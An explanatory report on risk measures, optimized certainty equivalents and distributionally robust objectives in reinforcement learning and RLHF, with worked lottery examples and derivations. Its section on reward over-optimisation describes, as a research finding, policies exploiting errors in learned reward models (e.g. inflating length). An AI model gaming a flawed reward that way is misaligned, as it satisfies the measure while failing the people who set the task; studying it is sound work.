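# Risk measures and distributionally robust objectives in reinforcement learning and language model training

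## What problem do risk measures and robust objectives address?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to control robots, to play games and, since about 2019, to fit language models to human preferences. The standard objective is to maximise the average reward. Risk measures and distributionally robust objectives are two alternatives to this objective. A risk measure summarises the distribution of rewards as one number that gives extra weight to one end of the distribution, usually the bad end. A distributionally robust objective uses the average reward under the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones, for cases where the true distribution is unknown. Both ideas came to machine learning from finance and operations research.

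### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (the program that learns) observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state.

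The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The physics of the room determines the transition probabilities, which the thermostat cannot change.

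The return is the total reward over one episode. If an episode lasts H steps, standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ],

where the expectation E averages over the randomness of the environment and of the policy's own choices. Many versions also discount later rewards by a factor below 1, which keeps the sum finite when the task never ends.

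### What the average hides

A lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. An agent that maximises the average return is indifferent between this lottery and a certain payment of 7, and prefers the lottery to a certain 6.99, even though only the lottery carries a risk of losing 20.

The mean is a good guide for somebody who will play thousands of times and can absorb the losses, since their result will average close to 7 per play. It is a poor guide for somebody who plays once, or whom a loss of 20 would ruin. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls the mean a risk-neutral objective and points out that human choices often depart from it, which matters most where safety is at stake.

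A risk measure is a rule that turns the distribution of an uncertain quantity into one number. The mean is one such rule and gives the lottery a value of 7, while a cautious rule gives it a lower value. The most widely used cautious rule is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the whole 10% chance of −20 and another 10% drawn from the chance of winning 10, so the CVaR is (−20 + 10)/2 = −5. An agent that maximises CVaR at this α would choose a certain payment of zero over the lottery. The CVaR is 4 at α = 0.5 and equals the mean at α = 1, so lowering α moves the objective from the mean towards the worst case. The mathematics does not determine α, so the decision maker has to choose it by judging how much bad luck they can bear.

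### Training a language model on preferences

The same vocabulary applies to language models, with a few changes. The state is a prompt and the action is a complete response. In the standard set-up the episode ends there, so the return is the reward for that one response. Episodes are longer in conversations over several turns and for agents that use tools. The larger change is to the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, as the thermostat's designer did for its reward, so developers learn the reward from human judgements. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and it has three steps.

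The developer begins by collecting comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and compared outputs. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yielded a batch of pairwise comparisons. To turn such choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

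P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Under this model, labels will therefore sometimes disagree even when every labeller is careful. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every response's reward for one prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons between responses therefore can't determine the absolute level of their rewards.

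The second step is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Write y⁺ for the response that the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the other. The loss on one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other one, and about 2.13 if 2 points lower. High-loss examples are therefore the comparisons where the model's ranking differs from the label.

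In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the language model itself, so that its responses earn high scores. The objective includes a brake:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy shifts probability to responses the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this kind of penalty as of 2026.

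This objective has an exact solution, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recall. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Such a reweighting is a tilt, in this case towards the good responses. Suppose that the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and that their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better one 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000, so at that setting even a small error in the reward model can decide almost completely which response a user sees.

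Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of reach. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x), and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Since that model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

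−E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ) ].

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs as if on an ordinary classification task. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The update's weight is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. DPO therefore already concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly, even without a robust objective.

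### Reward over-optimisation

A learned reward is an estimate, and optimising against it can exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The study then tracked the gold score while optimising policies against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

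The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. The gold score followed d(a − c·d) for best-of-n and d(a − c·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and c are fitted constants. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on runs with n up to 1,000 and then checked it on runs with n up to 60,000, so it does more than describe the data it was fitted to. Larger proxies had a smaller c, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

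Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the true score falls rather than just levelling off. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then choosing responses with higher proxy scores still raises the true reward on average, though by less than the proxy score rises. When the reward and noise have equal variances, the true reward rises by half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy may then produce answers far longer than any in that data. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does well on its task, but as judged by a measure that was flawed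 from the start.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no penalty, and they warn that the finding may be sensitive to training settings. It is consistent with the form of the penalty, which measures distance from the reference policy and contains no information about where the reward model is unreliable. The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the responses in place of a gold score.

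The models in these experiments are now old, and Gao and colleagues could not cleanly determine how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines that dependence, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. When labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of them were reversed, and the same pattern held with a slightly looser fit. More data helps, but so slowly that a policy under strong optimisation will usually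 face a reward that is wrong somewhere. This is still a laboratory result because the gold model is itself a network, and Gao and colleagues note that such a set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Four places where uncertainty enters

The lottery and the failing reward model involve different kinds of uncertainty, so a method that addresses one may not address the other.

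Returns can vary from one episode to the next even when the policy is fixed, every probability is known, and the rewards can be trusted. Examples include a lottery and a language model that gives a sound answer to a prompt on nine tries and a harmful one on the tenth. Risk measures apply directly to this kind of uncertainty.

The model of the environment may also be uncertain. Suppose the 10% chance of losing 20 is an estimate from past draws, and the records are compatible with anything from 5% to 20%. The mean of the lottery then lies between 4 and 8.5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general approach, which is to judge a policy by its return under the worst transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. For the lottery, the worst-case mean is 4. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls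 such a decision maker "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The decision maker averages outcomes within each candidate model, ignoring their spread, and is cautious only about which model is right. The set of candidate models is called the ambiguity set, and the next section shows that the worst case over a suitable ambiguity set can equal a risk measure.

With a learned reward, the reward function itself is uncertain. In the lottery example, the prize of 10 might be a painting, with 10 an appraiser's guess at its value. Repeating the lottery would never expose a bad guess, because the record shows the appraised value each time. Caution about low recorded rewards also offers little protection, since the harmful errors are among the responses with high scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026)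 adds that this uncertainty depends on the decision, because training changes the responses and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Problems can also arise earlier, in the preference data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lists several. People differ in what they like, labellers make mistakes and contradict one another, and a model's eventual users may have different preferences from the people who labelled its training data. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Preference shift means that future users' actual preferences differ from those in the training data, and label noise means that the recorded label is wrong. A comparison with a loss of 2.13 could result from either. Training should give it more weight if it reflects a preference that will be common among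 future users, and less weight if the labeller clicked on the wrong answer.

The later questions follow these four places. The first ones cover the mathematics of risk measures, then their use over many steps, where the model of the environment also matters, and on a language model's own outputs. The next ones cover uncertain rewards, then shift and then noise in preference data. The last one compares caution about the reward with robustness to bad labels.

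### Signs and terms

Papers on risk switch between rewards and losses, which reverses every inequality. In this report, higher rewards and returns are always better, so the bad outcomes are the low ones, while for losses the bad outcomes are the high ones. Written as a loss, the lottery has a loss of −10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, so its worst fifth is the top fifth, with an average of 5. A robust problem maximises the minimum over distributions when it is written with rewards, and minimises the maximum when it is written with losses. Xu and colleagues use the loss form.

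A "pessimistic" objective puts more weight on low returns or high-loss examples, and an "optimistic" one puts more weight on high returns or low-loss examples. In this report, α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages, so a smaller α is more cautious. Some papers use 1 − α as the level instead, so they refer to the average over the worst fifth of outcomes as CVaR at level 0.8.

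## How does an optimized certainty equivalent work, and why is it also a worst case over distributions?

An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) turns a utility function into a risk measure. One utility function gives CVaR, and others give other cautious rules. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, re-examined the idea, which they had first introduced in 1986. For an uncertain return X and a utility function u, the definition is

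OCE_u(X) = max over b of { b + E[ u(X − b) ] }.

Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, explain the formula as a choice between present and future consumption. Someone with an uncertain income X can consume an amount b now, which leaves an uncertain X − b for later. The OCE is the highest total value over all choices of b, counting b at face value and X − b at its expected utility.

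A lottery pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Any surplus left for later counts for nothing, and each unit of shortfall counts as −5. Taking nothing in advance gives a total of 0 − 5 × 0.1 × 20 = −10. Taking 10 leaves zero after a win and a shortfall of 30 after a loss, for a total of 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 30 = −5. Taking 12 causes a shortfall of 2 even after a win, and the total drops to −13. The best amount to take in advance, b, is 10, and the lottery is worth −5, which is its CVaR at α = 0.2.

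Wang and colleagues list the usual conditions for u to give a sensible measure: u is concave and non-decreasing, u(0) = 0, and u has slope 1 at zero, plus two technical conditions. (If u has a kink at zero, 1 must lie between the slopes on the two sides.) Because u is concave, it never rises above its tangent at zero, so u(t) ≤ t for every t. Hence b + E[u(X − b)] ≤ b + E[X − b] = E[X] for every b, and the OCE never exceeds the mean. If X is a certain payment c, choosing b = c reaches this bound, so the OCE is c.

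### CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance

CVaR comes from u(t) = min(t/α, 0), which gives

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[ max(b − X, 0) ] }.

Raising b by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and increases the subtracted term by 1/α times that amount, multiplied by the probability that X falls below b. The formula's value therefore rises until that probability reaches α, which happens at the α-quantile of X. There, the value is the quantile minus the average shortfall below it within the worst fraction α of outcomes, which equals the average of X over that fraction.

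Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived this formula in terms of losses, with 1 − α as the level. It is useful because one can optimise b and the decision together without first computing the quantile. When they replaced the distribution of asset returns with a finite sample, choosing the portfolio with the best CVaR became a linear program.

Many texts describe CVaR more simply, as the average of the outcomes at or below the α-quantile. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) gives that description only for continuous distributions. It can fail for discrete ones, such as the lottery. The lottery's 0.2-quantile is 10 and no outcome exceeds 10, so the simpler description averages every outcome and gives 7, while the actual CVaR is −5.

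Outcomes above the quantile have no effect on CVaR. At α = 0.1, the lottery is worth −20 whether the prize is 10 or 10,000. Wang and colleagues suggest addressing this with another OCE, whose utility has slope κ₁ < 1 for gains and κ₂ > 1 for losses. This OCE equals κ₁ times the mean plus (1 − κ₁) times a CVaR. With slopes of 0.5 and 3, the lottery is worth 1, halfway between its mean of 7 and a CVaR of −5.

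The entropic risk measure comes from u(t) = λ(1 − exp(−t/λ)). The quantity to maximise is then

b + λ − λ exp(b/λ) E[exp(−X/λ)].

Its derivative in b is zero when exp(b/λ) = 1/E[exp(−X/λ)], so the best b is −λ log E[exp(−X/λ)]. At this b the other two terms cancel, so the OCE equals b. For the lottery at λ = 10, E[exp(−X/λ)] is 0.9e^(−1) + 0.1e² ≈ 1.070, so the entropic value is −10 log 1.070 ≈ −0.68.

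Every outcome affects this measure, but good ones affect it less as they improve. If the prize grows without limit, its term in the expectation vanishes, and the value approaches −10 log(0.1e²) ≈ 3.03. At λ = 10, a decision maker would therefore prefer a guaranteed 3.1 to a gamble with a 90% chance of winning any prize, however large, and a 10% chance of losing 20.

Mean-variance, the classical criterion for portfolios, comes from the quadratic utility u(t) = t − ct². The objective is then E[X] − c E[(X − b)²], and the best b is the mean, which leaves E[X] − c Var(X). The lottery has a mean of 7 and a variance of 81, so at c = 0.05 it is worth 7 − 4.05 = 2.95. But u has to be non-decreasing, and this quadratic falls once t passes 1/(2c). Xu, Gao and He, as well as Wang and colleagues, therefore hold u constant at 1/(4c) beyond that point. They still list the result as mean minus c times variance,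 which is exact only if X never exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2c). Otherwise the OCE is higher. Drapeau, Kupper and Papapantoleon (2014), in *A Fourier approach to the computation of conditional value-at-risk*, more carefully call it "monotone mean–variance".

The difference matters because variance doesn't depend on the direction of a deviation. Reflecting the lottery about its mean gives one that pays 4 with probability 0.9 and 34 with probability 0.1. The mean is still 7 and the variance is still 81, so plain mean-variance gives 2.95 again, even though the lottery now never pays less than 4. The monotone version gives 4.56.

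Mean-variance is also an approximation to entropic risk. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, expand the entropic formula as

E[X] − Var(X)/(2λ) + (third central moment)/(6λ²) − …

The first two terms are mean-variance with c = 1/(2λ), and for a normal distribution the later terms are zero. For the lottery, the two-term approximation is close at λ = 100, where it gives 6.60 and the exact value is 6.56. At λ = 10 it is too high, giving 2.95 instead of −0.68, because the rare large loss makes the third moment strongly negative. At λ = 1 it is too low, giving −33.5 instead of −17.7, and −33.5 is below the lottery's worst outcome. Hahami and colleagues found the same defect when they applied the formula to a set of disagreeing reward models, an application discussed in a later section.

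### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. The properties below use V(X) for the value of an uncertain return X, where higher is better.

- Monotonicity: if Y pays at least as much as X in every case, then V(Y) ≥ V(X).
- Translation invariance: V(X + c) = V(X) + c for a certain amount c.
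- Positive homogeneity: V(kX) = kV(X) for every k ≥ 0.
- Superadditivity: V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y). (Papers that measure risk as a cost reverse the inequality and call it subadditivity.)

The last property means that diversification should not count against an investor. The quantile alone, known in finance as value at risk, lacks this property. At α = 0.15, the quantile of one lottery is 10, because the probability of a loss is only 0.1. Two independent lotteries produce at least one loss with probability 0.19, so the quantile of their sum is −10, although their separate quantiles add up to 20. CVaR at the same α is −10 for one lottery and −12 for the pair, which is better than the −20 obtained by valuing the two separately.

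| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus c × variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Monotone mean-variance | yes | yes | no | no |

Only CVaR is coherent. The entropic measure isn't homogeneous, meaning that its value doesn't always double when every payoff doubles. At λ = 10, doubling both payoffs of the lottery changes its value from −0.68 to −17.2, whereas homogeneity would require −1.35. Two independent copies of the lottery are together worth exactly twice as much as one, or −1.35, because entropic values add across independent returns.

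It's debatable whether this failure is a fault. Föllmer and Weber call positive homogeneity questionable because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any multiple of its size. A person who would accept a 10% chance of losing 20 need not accept a 10% chance of losing 20 million, even if the prize grows in proportion. Föllmer and Weber prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which keeps the first two properties and the benefit of diversification but drops homogeneity. Every OCE that meets the conditions on u belongs to this class after a change of sign. In practice, anyone who multiplies all the scores of a learned reward by 10 must also multiply λ by 10 to keep the same entropic ranking, while α needs no adjustment.

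### Entropic risk as a worst case

The definition of an OCE contains a single distribution, P, the assumed distribution of X. Yet the entropic measure is also the result of a contest over distributions. Imagine an adversary who can replace P with any distribution Q and wants the mean of X to be low, but who pays a price of λ for each unit of KL divergence between Q and P. The claim is that

−λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + λ KL(Q‖P) }.

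The proof needs only algebra. Write M for E_P[exp(−X/λ)] and define a tilted distribution Q* by

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(−x/λ) / M.

Dividing by M makes the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms and solve for x:

x = −λ log M − λ log[ Q*(x)/P(x) ].

Now average both sides under an arbitrary Q that gives no probability to outcomes impossible under P. (For any other Q the KL divergence is infinite, so the adversary would never choose it.)

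E_Q[X] = −λ log M − λ E_Q[ log(Q*/P) ].

Add the adversary's price, λ KL(Q‖P) = λ E_Q[log(Q/P)], to both sides. The two logarithms combine and P cancels:

E_Q[X] + λ KL(Q‖P) = −λ log M + λ E_Q[ log(Q/Q*) ] = −λ log M + λ KL(Q‖Q*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the right-hand side is smallest at Q = Q*, where it equals −λ log M. This proves the formula and shows that the worst distribution is Q*, which is P tilted exponentially towards low X.

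In the lottery at λ = 10, the tilt raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.1e²/1.070 ≈ 0.69. The mean falls from 7 to −10.72 and the penalty is 10.04, so the total is −0.68. Leaving P unchanged would incur no penalty but would give a total of 7. Making the loss certain would lower the mean to −20 and add a penalty of 10 log 10 ≈ 23.03, for a total of 3.03. The adversary has that option however large the prize is, so no prize could raise the lottery's value above 3.03.

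The penalty weight λ controls how far the adversary moves Q* from P. As λ grows, Q* approaches P and the value approaches the mean, while Q* concentrates on the worst outcome as λ shrinks towards zero.

### The link between u and a divergence

Other utilities correspond to other penalties on the adversary. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of x. Choose a convex function g with g(1) = 0 and set the penalty to E_P[g(w)]. Penalties of this form are called φ-divergences (some papers write g as φ). They measure how much Q differs from P, and KL is one of them. The adversary minimises E_P[wX + g(w)] over w ≥ 0, subject to E_P[w] = 1 so that Q is a probability distribution.

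The standard way to handle the constraint is to attach a multiplier b to it, which turns the objective into

b + E_P[ w(X − b) + g(w) ].

The adversary can now choose w separately for each outcome. The smallest value of wt + g(w), with t = X − b, depends only on t. Call it u(t):

u(t) = min over w ≥ 0 of { wt + g(w) }.

Maximising b + E_P[u(X − b)] over b then gives the OCE. The amount taken for certain, b, is therefore also the multiplier on the constraint that the adversary's probabilities sum to one. *Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) calls u the concave conjugate of g. The argument above shows only that the OCE can't exceed the worst case. Equality relies on the convexity of g and some regularity conditions.

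For the entropic measure, g(w) = λ(w log w − w + 1). The terms −w + 1 average to zero under P, so the penalty is λ KL(Q‖P). Their only role is to make u(0) = 0.

For CVaR, g is zero when w ≤ 1/α and infinite otherwise. The adversary may reweight for free up to a limit:

CVaR_α(X) = min of E_Q[X] over all Q with Q(x)/P(x) ≤ 1/α.

At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply any probability by at most five. It raises the chance of the loss from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, as before.

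For monotone mean-variance, g(w) = (w − 1)²/(4c), and the formula gives w = 1 − 2ct as long as this is positive. It reaches zero at t = 1/(2c), where u becomes flat, so the flat part of u keeps probabilities from going negative. Plain mean-variance can make them negative. On the reflected lottery at c = 0.05, it effectively gives the payoff of 34 a probability of −0.17, and so values the ticket at 2.95 even though it never pays less than 4.

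Föllmer and Weber explain that, under mild conditions, every convex risk measure is a worst case over distributions, with some penalty on each. The coherent ones are those whose penalties are all zero or infinite. A coherent measure is therefore a worst-case mean over the distributions with zero penalty, so maximising it is the same problem as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). CVaR is coherent, while the entropic measure has graded penalties, which Föllmer and Schied interpret as how seriously one takes each alternative model.

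The two forms give the same value, but people can have different reasons for using them. For a gambler who knows the odds exactly but can't afford a loss, Q is only a device for calculation. Somebody who doubts the 10% estimate can read Q as other odds that might be the true ones. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, connect this doubt to ambiguity aversion, the tendency in Ellsberg's thought experiment to prefer an urn with a known mix of coloured balls to one with an unknown mix. More draws from the lottery give the doubter a reason to narrow the set of distributions, but the gambler already knows the odds and has no reason to change α.

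### A penalty or a hard radius

DRO usually sets a limit rather than a price. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution within a radius ρ of P, and the adversary may use any of them for free. With KL as the distance, the worst-case mean is related to the entropic measure by

min of E_Q[X] over KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−X/λ)] − λρ }.

With a penalty, the user fixes λ and the distance from P to the worst-case distribution depends on X, whereas with a radius the user fixes the distance and λ adjusts. The tilted distribution for the lottery at λ = 10 has a KL divergence of 1.004 from P, so a radius of 1.004 gives the same worst-case distribution. The reported value changes from −0.68 to −10.72, because it no longer includes the penalty of 10 × 1.004 = 10.04.

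A fixed radius and a KL penalty also respond differently when the payoffs are scaled. If both payoffs double, the adversary with a fixed radius chooses the same distribution as before, and the value doubles to −21.4. With a fixed penalty weight of λ = 10, the adversary instead raises the probability of the loss from 0.69 to 0.98. A fixed radius therefore gives a coherent measure, while a KL penalty doesn't. Soft robust optimisation lies between the two. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) describes it as a bound on the worst expected cost over an infinite nested family of ambiguity sets instead of a single one, and notes that divergence-based sets connect it to the OCE.

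A ball around the observed distribution can shrink as data accumulates, and if it shrinks to a point, the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. Older ambiguity sets lack this practical advantage. Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance stays large however much data there is, and it would contain both the lottery and its reflection.

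### Reweighting outcomes or moving them

A ball based on KL contains only distributions that reweight the outcomes P already allows. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) notes that the Wasserstein distance has no such restriction. It measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. An adversary limited to a Wasserstein distance of 1 could move the lottery's 10% chance of −20 down to −30, but no KL ball around P, whatever its radius, contains a distribution that gives −30 a positive probability.

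The restriction is most serious for rare events. Suppose we know the lottery only from 20 draws. With probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, none of them is a loss. The observed distribution then puts all its probability on 10, and a KL ball of any radius around it contains no other distribution, so the worst case is always 10. The true lottery is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 30 = 3 from the observed distribution, so a Wasserstein ball of radius 3 includes it. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) makes this argument for discrete rare events. With a suitable radius, a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with high confidence, and the worst case over it is then a valid bound on the true expected cost.

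Not all divergences behave like KL. The 2019 review classifies them by whether the worst distribution can "suppress" an outcome, giving it zero probability when P gives it some, and whether it can "pop" an outcome, giving it some probability when P gives it none. The density-ratio bound behind CVaR allows suppression, which happens to outcomes above the quantile, but not popping. Even when a divergence allows popping, its value doesn't depend on how far the new outcome is from the observed ones. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared worst cases for uncertain demand under a divergence called Burg entropy and under the Wasserstein distance. In one example, the worst distribution under Burg entropy was lopsided and had gaps in its range, while the Wasserstein one matched intuition better. This is a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls when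 outcomes have a natural order, though a few numerical examples can't show that they are better in general.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that a Wasserstein radius of zero gives the sample average, while a radius as large as the greatest distance between two possible outcomes gives classical robust optimisation, which plans for the single worst outcome. If payoffs lie between −20 and 10, a radius of 30 is enough to give classical robust optimisation.

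If the adversary moves the return itself and payoffs can be any number, a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ doesn't change any choice between lotteries. Each unit of effort lowers the mean by exactly one unit, so the worst-case mean is E[X] − ρ for every lottery. Wasserstein balls become useful when the adversary moves something else, such as demand, a state or a prompt, and the return depends on it in a way that differs between decisions. The user then has to define the distance between two such things, which is straightforward for quantities of stock and much harder for pieces of text.

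### From adversary to helper

If the sign of the penalty and the direction of the optimisation both change, the adversary becomes a helper who wants the mean to be high and pays for every departure from P:

max over Q of { E_Q[X] − λ KL(Q‖P) } = λ log E_P[exp(X/λ)].

The proof is the earlier one with −X in place of X. The helper's best distribution is proportional to P(x) exp(x/λ), which shifts probability towards high returns. For the lottery at λ = 10, the probability of the loss falls from 0.1 to about 0.006 and the value is 9.00, compared with −0.68 for the pessimistic version and 7 for the mean. The optimistic value is closer to the mean than the pessimistic one because the lottery is skewed. In the expansion that Hahami and colleagues give, changing the sign reverses the variance term but not the third-moment term, so the two values are equally far from the mean only for symmetric distributions.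 CVaR also has an optimistic counterpart, the average of the best fraction α of returns, which is 10 for the lottery at α = 0.2.

The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback already has the optimistic form, where Q is the trained policy, P is the reference policy and λ is β. For each prompt, its maximum is β log E[exp(r/β)], with the expectation over responses from the reference policy. With only the KL penalty, optimization tilts the policy towards whatever responses score highly, so caution about the reward has to come from an additional term or a changed reward.

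Optimism also has deliberate uses. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set leads to upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which explore by trying actions whose rewards could plausibly be high. It also recovers many estimators from robust statistics, which deals with corrupted data. Those estimators use losses instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. The expression λ log E[exp(L/λ)] is optimistic if L is a reward and pessimistic if L is a loss. When L is the loss on each training example, the pessimistic version gives more weight to the examples that fit worst. The optimistic version, −λ log E[exp(−L/λ)], gives them less weight, so a few corrupted records have less influence.

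## Why is a risk measure harder to optimise over many steps than an average?

Averages split neatly into steps. Let V_h(s) be the highest average reward that an agent can still collect from state s at step h. The Bellman equation relates it to the values one step later:

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + E[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] },

where s′ is the next state. An algorithm can solve this equation backwards from the last step. The equation holds because the average return of an episode equals the average, over the possible next states, of the average returns from each of them. Rewards already collected add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state and step.

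CVaR and most other risk measures don't combine across steps the way an average does. Taking the CVaR of the return from each next state, and then the CVaR of those values over next states, generally gives a different result from taking the CVaR of the whole return. A risk-averse agent could therefore optimise either quantity, whereas the two are the same for a risk-neutral agent, which uses averages.

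### Static and iterated risk

Static risk applies a risk measure ρ once, to the whole return, giving ρ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H). Iterated risk applies ρ at every step, to that step's reward plus the value of what follows, giving ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …))). Some papers use "dynamic", "nested" or "recursive" instead of "iterated".

Suppose an agent can play ten times, independently, the lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.15, one play has a CVaR of −10, so the iterated CVaR of ten plays is −100. The static CVaR is about 23, because it depends on the total, in which the usual gains offset an occasional loss. If the agent could refuse to play and receive zero, it would refuse under the iterated objective, but under the static one it would prefer ten plays to none. The values differ because, in the worst-case form of CVaR, the static adversary can multiply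 the probability of any complete sequence of ten results by at most 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7, while the iterated adversary can multiply the chance of a loss by 6.7 at every play, whatever has happened before.

Iterated risk has a Bellman equation, which Xu, Gao and He write for any OCE:

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + OCE_u[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] }.

The only change is that an optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) replaces the expectation, and some optimal policy again depends only on the current state and step. The disadvantage, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022), is that caution compounds from step to step, which can make the agent far more conservative and the objective harder to interpret.

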